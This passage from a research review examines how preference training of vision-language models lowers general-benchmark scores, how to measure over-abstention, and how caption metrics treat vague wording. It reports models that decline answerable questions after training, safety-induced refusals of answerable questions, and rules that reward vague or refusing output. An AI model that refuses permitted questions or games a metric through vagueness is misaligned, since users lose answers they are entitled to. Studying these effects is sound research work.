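| LLaVA-1.5-7B | BPO | 62.0 / 45.3 / 59.8 | 66.1 / 57.8 / 64.8 | 1511 / 1409 / 1407 | 63.8 / 70.5 / 75.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | VLFeedback | 62.0 / 59.8 / 60.3 | 66.1 / 63.5 / 65.0 | 1511 / 1369 / 1423 | 63.8 / 72.1 / 73.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-RLHF | 62.0 / 60.7 / 60.9 | 66.1 / 64.5 / 64.8 | 1511 / 1416 / 1464 | 63.8 / 68.7 / 71.3 |
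| LLaVA-1.5-13B | BPO | 63.0 / 60.9 / 61.5 | 67.5 / 53.5 / 61.4 | 1497 / 1451 / 1474 | 71.2 / 74.1 / 74.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | BPO | 59.6 / 55.0 / 59.2 | 75.8 / 73.7 / 75.6 | 1580 / 1545 / 1551 | 80.0 / 72.9 / 73.7 |

After ordinary DPO on BPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 17 points on GQA and 8 on SEED-Bench, but its LLaVA-Bench score rose by 7 points and its Cover score on AMBER also increased. The model gave fuller descriptions but did worse on short questions, so saying less does not explain these losses. LLaVA-OneVision lost less on GQA and SEED-Bench, but its LLaVA-Bench score fell by 7 points and its Cover score also dropped.

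MME has two questions per image. The score for each part is the percentage of questions answered correctly plus the percentage of images with both questions answered correctly, so the maximum for perception, which has ten parts, is 2,000. If errors are independent, a drop in the perception score from 1,511 to 1,409 means that accuracy fell from about 83 to 79 percent.

The other two datasets lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores on GQA and SEED-Bench by only 1 to 3 points. That could be because their pairs are better or because there were far fewer of them. The amount of data can't explain all the differences, since VLFeedback lowered the MME perception score by 142 points, more than BPO did with 18 times as many pairs.

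### The easy-pair explanation

Qiu and colleagues attribute the losses to easy pairs, in which the rejected response is obviously worse. They set aside a tenth of the BPO pairs, sorted them into four groups by estimated difficulty, and tracked their DPO scores during training. The scores rose fastest for the easiest group and stayed lower for the hardest. They argue that the model overfits to obvious differences and learns too little from subtle ones, which harms its general performance.

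DA-DPO estimates each pair's difficulty before training, using two gaps between the chosen and the rejected response. One is the difference in how well they match the image according to CLIP. The other is the difference in their log-probabilities under LLaVA-1.5-7B. A large gap marks an easy pair. The method rescales each gap to a number between 0 and 1, according to where it falls in a normal distribution fitted to the dataset. With $\hat c$ for the rescaled CLIP gap and $\hat m$ for the rescaled LLaVA gap, training uses

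$$
\hat\beta = 1 + \frac{a_c\,\hat c + a_m\,\hat m}{a_c + a_m}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(\hat\beta\,(s(y_w)-s(y_l))\bigr)\bigr]
$$

Here $a_c$ and $a_m$ are the shares of pairs in which CLIP and LLaVA prefer the chosen response, which are 77 and 64 percent on BPO. The DPO scores $s$ use $\beta = 0.2$. $\hat\beta$ runs from 1 for the hardest pairs to 2 for the easiest, so the effective $\beta$ runs from 0.2 to 0.4.

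DA-DPO lets the model learn easy pairs quickly and then gives them little weight. If $g$ is the gap between a pair's two scores, the pair's weight in widening that gap is $\hat\beta\,\sigma(-\hat\beta g)$. At the start $g$ is zero, and the easiest pair has twice the weight of the hardest. Their weights are equal once $g$ reaches about 0.88, and at a gap of 2 the easiest pair's weight is 0.04 and the hardest pair's is 0.12.

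It recovered more than four fifths of LLaVA-1.5-7B's losses on GQA and SEED-Bench but none of the loss on MME perception. However, the ordinary DPO model in this comparison is one that BPO's developers released, with a $\beta$ of 0.1. DA-DPO's effective $\beta$ averages about 0.3, which by itself keeps a model closer to its starting point. Qiu and colleagues also tried ordinary DPO with higher values:

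| Training on BPO | GQA | SEED-Bench | MME perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 45.3 | 57.8 | 1409 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.2$ | 58.5 | 47.9 | 1369 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.3$ | 56.8 | 54.7 | 1387 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.4$ | 58.9 | 55.4 | 1402 |
| DA-DPO | 59.8 | 64.8 | 1407 |

Ordinary DPO already reaches 58.5 on GQA with a $\beta$ of 0.2, so most of the recovery there doesn't require difficulty estimates. DA-DPO's advantage on SEED-Bench is more convincing, since it beats every ordinary DPO run by at least 7 points.

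Removing easy pairs tests the explanation more directly, and the results do not fit it well. When Qiu and colleagues removed 10, 25 or 50 percent of the easy pairs, their models scored between 53 and 56 on GQA but only 50 to 52 on SEED-Bench, where the model trained on all the pairs scored higher. Filtering may also discard useful variety, as they suggest, which would mean that the easy pairs do some good.

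"Overfitting" is also a strange word for what they measured, because the scores rose on pairs the model had not trained on, so it had learned something general about easy pairs. In another experiment, they trained a separate model on each quarter of the data, from hardest to easiest. This could have shown whether easy pairs lower GQA scores, but they report only hallucination benchmarks for those models.

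Research on text-only models doesn't settle whether easy or hard pairs are better, either. Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues note in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* that earlier studies contradict each other.

### Vision, answer format or too strong an update

After DPO on BPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions of AMBER's images mentioned more of the objects present, and the share of mentioned objects that were wrong fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent. The descriptions should have become worse if the model had simply lost visual ability. The results for different values of $\beta$ are also hard to explain that way. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2 improved GQA by 13 points and lowered SEED-Bench by 10, and it seems unlikely that the model's visual ability got much better for one test and much worse for the other.

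A change in how the model phrases its answers could lower its GQA score. GQA requires an exact match, so "The car is red" gets no credit when the expected answer is "red". If the chosen responses in the training pairs are mostly full sentences, the model may drift away from one-word answers, and its score will fall even when it identifies the color correctly. Yes/no tests should be affected less, and LLaVA-1.5-7B's F1 on POPE fell by only 1.5 points. Scores on free-form tests such as LLaVA-Bench might even improve.

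The 13B model fits this explanation less well. It lost 2 points on GQA and 14 on SEED-Bench, so the problem would have to be with option letters instead of short answers. Some of these changes may just be differences between training runs. Replacing the CLIP model that estimates difficulty with a larger one lowered DA-DPO's SEED-Bench score from 64.8 to 56.2, while Cover barely changed (57.4 to 57.1). With the larger CLIP and a different language-model estimate, the SEED-Bench score returned to 65.5. Qiu and colleagues describe performance as similar across these choices, which is true of the captions but not of SEED-Bench.

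They report no check of answer length or format, so the format explanation is only a plausible guess. Testing it would take little effort. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) compares open-ended with five-option accuracy on a visual task for 12 models, and reruns three of them without the images. The same comparisons could be made before and after preference training. A loss in only one answer format would suggest that the format is the cause. A loss in both formats, along with a smaller gap between the trained model's scores with and without images, would suggest that the model makes less use of the image.

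The third possibility is that training simply moved the model too far. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, provide some of the best evidence for this. They rebuilt Antidote, an earlier preference-training method for questions that wrongly assume an object is in the picture, and trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same data recipe with two sets of training settings:

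| Version | False assumptions rejected | MME perception | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6% | 1493 | 38.0 |
| Antidote, original settings | 40% | 1423 | 35.3 |
| Antidote, settings from a search | 82% | 1220 | 31.8 |

The settings that taught the intended behaviour more thoroughly also lowered scores far more on both general tests. The strength of the update therefore matters, although this doesn't show which ability or habit the model lost. Update strength also can't fully explain the results for BPO, where a higher $\beta$ recovered most of the loss on GQA but not on SEED-Bench.

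A change in answer format, together with a weak restraint on the update, seems the most likely explanation for the large GQA loss. This loss is also the least typical result in the study. A single released model scored 45.3, while every other ordinary DPO run on LLaVA-1.5-7B scored between 53 and 61.

The loss on MME perception is smaller but much more consistent, appearing in all five rows of the main comparison after both DPO and DA-DPO. Answer format is unlikely to explain it, because MME uses yes/no questions. The model may have become more reluctant to say yes, or it may have lost some skill that the preference pairs didn't cover, such as recognising landmarks. Separate scores for the ten subtasks would help distinguish these explanations, but Qiu and colleagues give only the total.

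### Models that keep their scores

Khayatan and colleagues' own method, HalluVL-DPO, shows that such losses are avoidable, at least on one model. It trains on 20,000 pairs, many of them about questions like "What color is the chair?" for a picture without a chair. The chosen response is the more accurate one, and in one version pairs with a clearer difference in meaning count more. These are the results for the unweighted version, including ScienceQA, a multiple-choice science test:

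| Model | CHAIRi | MME perception | MME cognition | ScienceQA | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 6.6 → 5.9 | 1702 → 1697 | 604 → 601 | 81.1 → 82.2 | 64.6 → 65.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 13.9 → 3.1 | 1493 → 1360 | 299 → 287 | 65.5 → 62.7 | 38.0 → 34.5 |

Khayatan and colleagues say that the method largely preserves general performance. This is true of Qwen2-VL, but LLaVA-1.5 did worse on all four general tests. LLaVA-1.5 also changed more in the intended direction, going from rejecting 6 percent of false assumptions to 84 percent, while Qwen2-VL went from 58 to 80 percent. Qwen2-VL, the newer model, may have kept its general scores partly because it needed less correction. The researchers also chose their training settings to avoid losses on other tasks, so the results may slightly overstate how well the method preserves general performance.

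LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on questions about objects that were in the picture fell from 94.9 to 87.4 percent, while its accuracy on absent objects rose. This looks like a shift toward answering no, which would also lower MME scores. Qwen2-VL's accuracy on present objects didn't fall, and its MME score didn't fall by any meaningful amount. Two models are too few to establish a link between this shift and MME scores, and the shift wouldn't explain LLaVA-1.5's lower ScienceQA score.

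Newer models can also improve. *VaPR* (2025) uses pairs whose responses are similar in length and style, and reports average gains of 2 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 1 percent for the 7B version. By contrast, when Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with DA-DPO on 50,000 BPO pairs, its GQA score fell from 62.5 to 56.4 and its POPE F1 from 88.6 to 80.6. Starting from a stronger model therefore does not prevent such losses, and the choice of pairs probably matters a great deal.

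Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DAMA*, give the same easy-pair explanation as Qiu and colleagues but found much smaller losses. They trained LLaVA-1.5 on RLAIF-V's 22,000 pairs for four passes, updating all the model's weights. Ordinary DPO lowered the MM-Vet score from 31.6 to 30.4 for the 7B model and from 36.1 to 35.4 for the 13B. Their method, which adjusts $\beta$ for each pair's difficulty and for how well the model currently separates the pairs, raised the scores to 32.8 and 36.4.

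MM-Vet has 218 questions, so differences of about a point could easily be noise, and there may have been no loss to repair. The test can detect larger losses, as it did with RLHF-V's pairs. Ordinary DPO improved both models on LLaVA-Bench, the other general test. Both tests accept free-form answers, so neither would show that a model had stopped giving one-word answers. Lee found no significant change on MMStar, a multiple-choice test, in any of the four trained models.

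The strongest claim about preserved ability is for a method that edits weights instead of training on preferences. Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models without Performance Degradation*, compare a model's internal activations for accurate and hallucinated descriptions. They isolate the part of the hallucinated activations that the accurate ones can't account for, then remove that part from the weights most closely aligned with it. They report cutting hallucinations by 23.4 percent while keeping 97.4 percent of general ability, measured by LLaVA-Bench and MME.

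It is hard to see how those two tests could give the 97.4 percent figure. On LLaVA-Bench, the edited LLaVA-1.5-7B improved in both accuracy (5.59 to 6.39 out of 10) and detail (4.72 to 5.52). The figure does match the model's BLEU score, which measures word overlap with reference captions and fell from 15.72 to 15.31, or 97.4 percent of its original value. If the figure comes from this result, it describes captions of at most 64 tokens.

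After training against hallucination, LLaVA-1.5 rose slightly on AMBER's Cover measure, from 50.5 to 51.2, and on MMMU, a test of college-level problems, from 35.7 to 36.5. Its MMHal-Bench score fell from 2.26 to 1.57, although its hallucination rate on that test also fell slightly. Zhu and colleagues describe these results as better response quality, but the lower MMHal-Bench score suggests that the answers became less useful.

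### What an average can hide

An overall score can stay stable while scores on individual benchmarks rise and fall. After DA-DPO training on BPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 18 percent higher on LLaVA-Bench, but 4 percent lower on GQA, 2 percent lower on SEED-Bench and 7 percent lower on MME perception. These changes average to a gain of 1.4 percent, although three of the four scores fell, and someone who needs short factual answers would prefer the model without DA-DPO.

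A loss in one category can also be hard to detect in a benchmark's overall score. On MMStar, a five-point loss in one of the six categories lowers the total by only 0.8 points. The total's standard error is about 1.2 points, so the drop would usually be indistinguishable from noise. In Fazli and colleagues' results, fine-grained perception usually fell while the overall score changed little. VaPR's small average gains come mostly from tests of visual perception, including SEED-Bench and MMStar, with little or no improvement on MMMU.

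Reporting only some of a benchmark's categories can hide as much as averaging them all. Zhu and colleagues ran only the existence, count, position and colour parts of MME, which has 14 parts. These four are the closest to object hallucination, so a method against it is most likely to help there. The ten they left out include text reading, landmark recognition and all four cognition parts, where unintended damage would be easier to find.

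## Declining to answer questions that have an answer

Most general benchmarks contain only answerable questions and count a refusal as a wrong answer. A lower score therefore doesn't show whether a model made more mistakes or declined more often.

A test of whether a model declines appropriately needs both answerable and unanswerable questions. Suppose a user asks what a shop sign in a photograph says. If the sign is clearly visible, declining to answer is an over-abstention. If the sign is outside the frame, declining is a justified refusal, and any wording the model gives is a fabricated answer.

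Among the answerable questions, let $C$ be the number of correct answers, $W$ the number of wrong answers and $O$ the number of over-abstentions. Among the unanswerable ones, let $J$ be the number of justified refusals and $F$ the number of fabricated answers. With $N$ questions in total,

$$
\text{answer rate} = \frac{C+W+F}{N}, \qquad \text{accuracy on answered questions} = \frac{C}{C+W+F}
$$

$$
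\text{abstention precision} = \frac{J}{J+O}, \qquad \text{abstention recall} = \frac{J}{J+F}
$$

Abstention precision is the share of refusals that are justified, and abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines.

### A thousand questions

Suppose a test has 900 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions, and a model that answers all of them gets 720 right. After training, it declines 80 of the unanswerable questions and 90 of the answerable ones, including 45 that it would have got right.

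| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 720 | 675 |
| Wrong answers to answerable questions | 180 | 135 |
| Over-abstentions | 0 | 90 |
| Fabricated answers | 100 | 20 |
| Justified refusals | 0 | 80 |
| Answer rate | 100% | 83% |
| Share of answers that are wrong | 28% | 19% |

The error rate falls by a third, and the user gets 45 fewer correct answers. Abstention recall is 80 percent, but precision is 47 percent, so more than half of the refusals are of questions that have an answer. Half of those refusals replace wrong answers, and most users would probably prefer a refusal to a wrong answer.

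Whether declining is worthwhile depends on how common unanswerable questions are. Here the model gives up 45 correct answers to avoid 125 wrong ones. If only 10 of the 1,000 questions were unanswerable and the model declined at the same rates, it would give up about 50 correct answers to avoid about 58 wrong ones. Its abstention precision would then be about 7 percent, compared with 89 percent on a test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. High precision on such a test is therefore weak evidence of high precision in ordinary use, where most questions probably have an answer.

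### Comparing models at the same answer rate

Any model can lower its error rate by answering only the questions it is most likely to get right, so the error rate needs to be read together with the answer rate. The risk-coverage curve plots the share of answers that are wrong ("risk") against the share of questions answered ("coverage"). *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on the option to reject a case, and its modern form to El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010.

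To draw the curve, researchers rank a model's answers by confidence, keep only the most confident share $c$, and record the risk $r(c)$. The area under the curve summarises the result, and lower is better:

$$
\text{AURC} = \int_0^1 r(c)\,dc
$$

A model trained to refuse normally has one answer rate, which gives a single point instead of a curve. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), a paper on text models, therefore sets a confidence threshold for the model that has not learned to refuse, so that both models answer the same share of questions, and then compares their risks. Lee similarly compares captions at equal recall.

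In the 1,000-question example, the trained model makes 155 errors in 830 answers. Suppose the original model declined the 170 questions on which it was least confident. If 125 of those answers would have been wrong, it would also make 155 errors, and a confidence threshold would have worked as well as training. If only 80 would have been wrong, its error rate would be 24 percent, compared with 19 percent for the trained model, and the trained model would be better at choosing which questions to decline.

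### Training that targets refusal

Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, trained LLaVA-1.5 to decline a question about something in a clear picture when it lacks the fact needed to answer. They asked the model each question ten times and labeled the question "known" if at least seven answers were right. The known questions served as answerable controls.

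For known questions, the training pairs preferred the correct answer to a refusal. For unknown questions, they preferred a refusal to a wrong answer that the model had given. The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce the preferred responses, and then applied DPO or a related method. These are the results for the 7B model, as shares of all 3,000 test questions, of which 60 percent were known and 40 percent unknown:

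| Training | Correct answers | Refusals of unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 1.8% |
| SFT | 34.4% | 32.7% |
| SFT, then DPO | 51.9% | 5.5% |
| SFT, then CPO | 44.4% | 13.9% |
| SFT, then ORPO | 45.9% | 14.1% |

SFT taught the model to decline about four fifths of the unknown questions, but the model also lost a quarter of its correct answers. DPO raised correct answers above their original level but lost most of the justified refusals. Song and colleagues rank the methods by the sum of correct answers and justified refusals, which puts SFT first in this setting. This gives a justified refusal the same weight as a correct answer, and many users would disagree with that weighting.

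"Unknown" here means unknown to the model. A botanist might be able to name a pictured plant that the model can't identify, so some of these refusals would be over-abstentions by a standard based only on the image.

Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, compared post-training methods on three newer models. They trained each model on 10,000 examples and then asked 900 questions that the images couldn't answer. The table gives the share of those questions that each model declined without any instruction about refusing:

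| Model | Before training | SFT | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | 87.7% | 40.4% | 83.9% | 20.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | 90.3% | 31.1% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% | 94.9% | 88.7% | 94.2% | 38.9% |

DPO raised the refusal rate by 54 points on Qwen2.5-VL-7B but by less than 5 on InternVL3-8B, so knowing the training method isn't enough to predict how much refusals will rise. Many refusals also came with an attempt to answer. After ORPO, a third of InternVL3-2B's responses contained both. A third of the test questions were subjective or philosophical, and declining isn't obviously the best response to those.

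The study only weakly tests whether the trained models still answer questions that have an answer. None of them refused any of 176 requests to explain what was in an image, and accuracy on MMMU didn't change significantly. But a model can always find something to say about an image, and MMMU's multiple-choice format may discourage refusals. The researchers didn't ask specific, answerable questions about the same images. A refusal rate of 95 percent could therefore come from a model that recognises missing evidence or from one that declines most open questions that are difficult.

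Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, used a better control, the same question with the right image. They wanted models to stop answering questions about images they had not received. Their method, TIDE, first trains the connector to match questions with their images. It then shows the model each training question four times, with the right image, a black image, a wrong image from the same field (such as another chest X-ray) and a wrong image from a different field. The model learns to answer when it has the right image and decline in the other three cases.

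These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 new questions, averaged over four training runs that differed only in their random seed:

| Image and response | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Black image, unsupported answer | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image from another field, unsupported answer | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image from the same field, unsupported answer | 37.5% | 24.4% |
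| Right image, over-abstention | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The over-abstention rate ranged from 3.5 to 25 percent across the four runs. InternVL3-8B's rate varied more, from 6 percent in one run to 44 percent in the other. In the second run, the model's accuracy with the right image fell from 52.9 to 35.9 percent.

Much of this variation may come from how readily each model declines rather than how well it recognises a wrong image. When the researchers equalised the over-abstention rates of two of the Qwen models by adjusting the score of the token that begins a refusal, the difference between the models' rates of unsupported answers fell from 8.1 points to at most 2.7.

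Qwen's accuracy with the right image hardly fell, going from 47.0 percent before training to between 45.7 and 52.6 percent after it. In one ablation, training on right images alone raised accuracy on a development set from 49.0 to 56.2 percent, with no refusals. Adding the black and wrong images gave an accuracy of 51.8 percent and an over-abstention rate of 22 percent. Learning to decline therefore seems to have lowered accuracy by about 4 points, but a comparison with the original model would not show this because the rest of the training raised accuracy.

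Ahmed and colleagues also used HallusionBench, a set of yes/no questions that includes visual illusions and edited figures. All 951 of its questions with images have an answer. The original Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined 0.1 percent of them, and the main trained model declined 4.0 percent. A third version, with only the first stage of training and a separate gate to reject images that didn't seem to match the question, declined 8.2 percent. Without the gate, that version would have been wrong on 67 percent of the rejected questions and 39 percent of the accepted ones, so the gate mostly removed wrong answers.

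The change in the answers the models did give may matter more than those refusals. When the researchers scored responses by matching the words "yes" and "no", the main trained model was right on 65.5 percent of the image questions it answered, compared with 71.4 percent for the original. Models with the second stage of training answered yes to 55 to 67 percent of the image questions, up from 30 percent. When GPT-4 graded the responses, there was no significant change in overall accuracy, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

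*Can Video LLMs Refuse to Answer?* (2025) reports that training video models to decline unanswerable questions also made them refuse some questions they had answered correctly before the training.

### Counting the correct answers lost

Overall accuracy can also hide the loss of correct answers when training corrects other mistakes at the same time. Zhang (2026) counted these losses and corrections separately in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*. The test had 5,626 answerable and 5,052 unanswerable multiple-choice questions, and a model declined by choosing "none of the above". Every method started from the same version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which had already learned the answering task.

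| Method | Unanswerable questions declined | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.6% | – | – |
| SFT on refusals | 87.5% | 140 | 33 |
| CLIP-UP | 64.7% | 62 | 41 |
| Classifier, default threshold | 92.2% | 298 | 0 |
| Classifier, threshold for at most 0.5% loss | 74.1% | 8 | 0 |
| Classifier, threshold for no loss | 61.9% | 0 | 0 |

CLIP-UP gives the model an extra signal about how well the image and text match. With this signal, the model lost 62 correct answers to answerable questions but corrected 41 wrong ones, so its accuracy on those questions fell by only 0.4 points.

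The classifier uses the model's scores for its first token to predict whether a question is answerable, and replaces the answer with "none of the above" if it predicts that the question is not. The three classifier rows differ only in the threshold for this prediction. Zhang chose the two stricter thresholds on separate questions. With the default threshold, the classifier declined 18 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions than with the 0.5 percent limit, but lost 290 more correct answers.

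SFT's losses were 2.5 percent of the answerable questions, much less than in Song and colleagues' experiment. On a second test with 912 answerable questions, SFT lost 4 correct answers and corrected 5 wrong ones. Refusal training therefore doesn't always make a model lose many correct answers, at least when one of the listed options is a refusal.

### Changing refusals without training

Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested three models from 2025 without retraining them. They took 2,079 questions from existing benchmarks and made slightly under half of them unanswerable, for example by masking part of the image or rewriting the question. The rest served as answerable controls.

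They tried the ordinary prompt, a prompt that warned of consequences for wrong answers, and a system in which a second copy of the model checked each answer and could replace it with "I don't know". These are results for the 553 questions based on MMMU. The last column follows from the published refusal rates:

| Model and setting | Answerable questions, correct | Unanswerable questions, declined | Answerable questions, declined |
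|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, ordinary prompt | 60.7% | 1.2% | about 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, warning | 59.7% | 41.7% | about 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, checker | 38.2% | 82.9% | about 50% |
| GPT-5, ordinary prompt | 68.3% | 4.9% | about 1% |
| GPT-5, warning | 61.8% | 37.2% | about 11% |
| GPT-5, checker | 53.6% | 61.7% | about 22% |

With the ordinary prompt, both models answered almost every question. The warning made Claude Sonnet 4.5 decline many more unanswerable questions, and it still gave almost as many correct answers. The checker declined twice as many unanswerable questions, but it also declined half of the answerable ones.

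The models also declined more readily when the fault was in the question than when it was in the image. In one setting with the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 78.5 percent of the questions that the researchers had rewritten to be impossible, but only 26.2 percent of those for which they had masked or cropped the image. The masked and cropped images are the more relevant case for grounding.

*From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) reports that the internal activations of vision-language models clearly separate answerable from unanswerable questions, but that the models' answers don't reflect this distinction.

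Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, tried to use such signals in LLaVA-1.6-7B without changing its weights. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into simpler features. They found features that are active when the model correctly declines and others that are active when it correctly answers, then strengthened the first group and weakened the second. Their tests include answerable controls. These are the results on UNK-VQA, a multiple-choice test with an "Unanswerable" option:

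| Method | Answerable questions, correct | Unanswerable questions, declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 33.2% |
| Prompt encouraging refusal | 6.1% | 93.8% |
| Threshold on the model's estimate that it is right | 30.4% | 48.5% |
| Steering without the autoencoder | 33.1% | 45.2% |
| Dr. No | 31.5% | 50.3% |

Dr. No gained about 2.9 points on unanswerable questions for each point it lost on answerable ones. The simpler form of steering gained about 2.7, so the autoencoder added little here. The prompt did very badly on this test, but on another benchmark, MM-UPD, it lowered accuracy on answerable questions by only 5 to 13 points. A prompt that works well on one set of questions may therefore make a model decline far too many answerable questions in another.

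Safety training may also make models decline questions they could answer. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) examined refusals on VQA-v2, a set of questions about photographs. Suppressing the internal signals associated with refusal made Qwen3-VL, LLaVA-1.6 and Phi-3-Vision decline less often, and their new answers generally matched the images. At least some of the refusals were therefore not due to missing visual information.

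### Does training against caption hallucination have the same effect?

All the training methods above include refusals in their training data. RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and similar methods instead train a model to make fewer errors in the text it writes. There is very little direct evidence that such training causes over-abstention. No study seems to have counted these models' refusals on both answerable and unanswerable questions. Their lower yes ratio on POPE doesn't show over-abstention, because "no" is an answer.

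In the closest training experiment, the model did not become more likely to decline questions that have an answer. Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 12,000 examples from LRV-Instruction, a dataset meant to reduce hallucination. Half of the examples taught the model to reject false assumptions about an image. After training, the model declined 1.4 percent of questions when shown the right image, compared with 1.6 percent before. When shown a black or wrong image, it gave unsupported answers to 74 percent of questions, up from 45 percent. But this was a single run of supervised training, and preference training might have a different effect.

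Khayatan and colleagues' preference training made LLaVA-1.5 less accurate on questions about objects in the picture. But many of their preference pairs trained the model to reject false assumptions, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of training on captions.

Some methods that act while the model writes can even remove justified refusals. One is VCD, which contrasts the original image with a distorted copy. In *Lost in Contrast*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested VCD with nine models on a dish-recognition task and on 346 answerable and 166 unanswerable questions from VizWiz, a collection of photographs and questions from blind people. VCD turned some justified refusals into wrong answers, even when the prompt invited the model to decline.

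This happens because the invitation to decline often has a stronger effect with the distorted image. Suppose it raises the score of a refusal, relative to a specific answer, by 2 with the original image and by 3 with the distorted one. At its usual strength, VCD doubles the first number and subtracts the second, which leaves an increase of 1. Giving the invitation only with the original image would leave an increase of 4, and in practice it made one model decline about three quarters of all the dish questions. Zhang and colleagues changed the calculation to keep the increase of 2 from the original image.

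The same change can also affect caption errors and refusals differently. Shukor, Rame and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Task Performance*, gave ten early open models example questions and answers in the prompt. More examples helped the models decline absurd questions, but using more than four increased hallucination in the caption test.

Caption training probably has only a small effect on how often LLaVA-1.5 declines to answer. If neither response in a preference pair is a refusal, the loss doesn't directly make refusals more probable. LLaVA-1.5 also rarely declines, so its own responses would supply few refusals to learn from. The risk of more refusals could be greater for newer models that decline more often, such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, if the training also includes questions. A ranking rule that counts only false claims would give a refusal a perfect score, so the model could learn to decline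 more.

A direct test would be to give LLaVA-1.5 and RLAIF-V the same answerable and unanswerable questions and count all five outcomes. If RLAIF-V declined more often, LLaVA-1.5 could be given a confidence threshold that made it answer as often as RLAIF-V. The two could then be compared to check whether RLAIF-V had become better at choosing which questions to decline or just more likely to decline any question.

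## What readers and judges make of vague or brief descriptions

A model can be cautious by giving less detail instead of declining to answer. "Less detail" can mean four things. If a photograph shows a Dalmatian on a park bench, a description can use fewer words, such as "a Dalmatian on a bench" instead of "the image features a Dalmatian that is sitting on a bench". It can name fewer objects and leave out the bench. It can use less specific terms, such as "a dog" or "an animal". Or it can hedge, with "what appears to be a dog".

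Of shorter, vaguer and more hedged wording, only shorter wording loses no information. Lee's results show that the preference-trained versions of LLaVA-1.5 name fewer objects while their captions stay long, but the results don't show whether the wording also became vaguer or more hedged.

### How CHAIR counts each wording

Rohrbach and colleagues published CHAIR's code and word list, which show how it treats each version. The list has 31 words for dogs, including "poodle", "spaniel" and "mutt", but neither "Dalmatian" nor "animal" is on it.

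| Wording | If the image shows a dog | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| "a dog" | Correct mention | Hallucination |
| "a Dalmatian" | Not counted | Not counted |
| "an animal" | Not counted | Not counted |
| "what appears to be a dog" | Correct mention | Hallucination |
| "a spaniel" | Correct mention | Hallucination |
| "a dog or a cat" | One correct mention, one hallucination | Two hallucinations |

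(The last row assumes that there is no cat.) The scorer therefore counts "spaniel" as correct for the Dalmatian but gives "Dalmatian" no credit. It also matches some vague words to objects, counting "vessel" as a boat and "container" as a bowl.

CHAIR counts a wrong object as a hallucination even if the description hedges, and a hedge that offers two options can add an error. But changing an uncertain "dog" to "animal" removes the risk of a hallucination, just as leaving the dog out would. Both changes lower object recall by the same amount, so some of the recall that trained models lose could come from vaguer words instead of missing objects.

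Methods that check claims one at a time can also favour vagueness, because a broader claim is always at least as likely to be true as a narrower one. If a model assigns a probability of 70 percent to "a Dalmatian" and 95 percent to "a dog", it must assign at least 95 percent to "an animal". A ranking rule that counts only false claims would favour "an animal", even though it is the least informative of the three.

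Some newer metrics work without a fixed word list. Petryk, Chan and colleagues (2024) have a language model extract the objects from a caption and compare their meanings with those of reference objects, so "Dalmatian" can match "dog". *SPECS* (2025) retrains CLIP to reward correct details and penalise wrong ones. *SPECI* (Luu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) splits captions into single facts and scores how specific they are, including how fine-grained the terms are.

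Such measures could fill a gap in the results of papers like *MCM-DPO* (2025), which uses preference training to improve alt text, the short image descriptions that screen readers read aloud. The method lowered LLaVA-1.6's hallucination rate on AMBER by 42.6 percent, to 27.9 percent, and kept object coverage the same or slightly higher. This suggests that the model didn't reduce hallucination by leaving objects out, but coverage doesn't measure how precisely the text describes each object.

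### Measuring specificity separately from length

*When More Words Say Less* (Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss, 2026) defines specificity as how well a description picks out its image from a set of other images, called the contrast set. The study used 5,000 COCO images, spread evenly over the 80 categories. "A dog" fits at least 60 or so of those images, "an animal" fits more than 600, and "a Dalmatian" probably fits very few.

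They used CLIP to score how well each description $d$ matches every image. The measure of specificity is the rank of the description's own image $I^*$:

$$
\text{rank}(d) = 1 + \bigl|\{\,j : \text{CLIPScore}(I_j, d) > \text{CLIPScore}(I^*, d)\,\}\bigr|
$$

A rank of 1 means that none of the other 4,999 images matches the description better, so lower is better.

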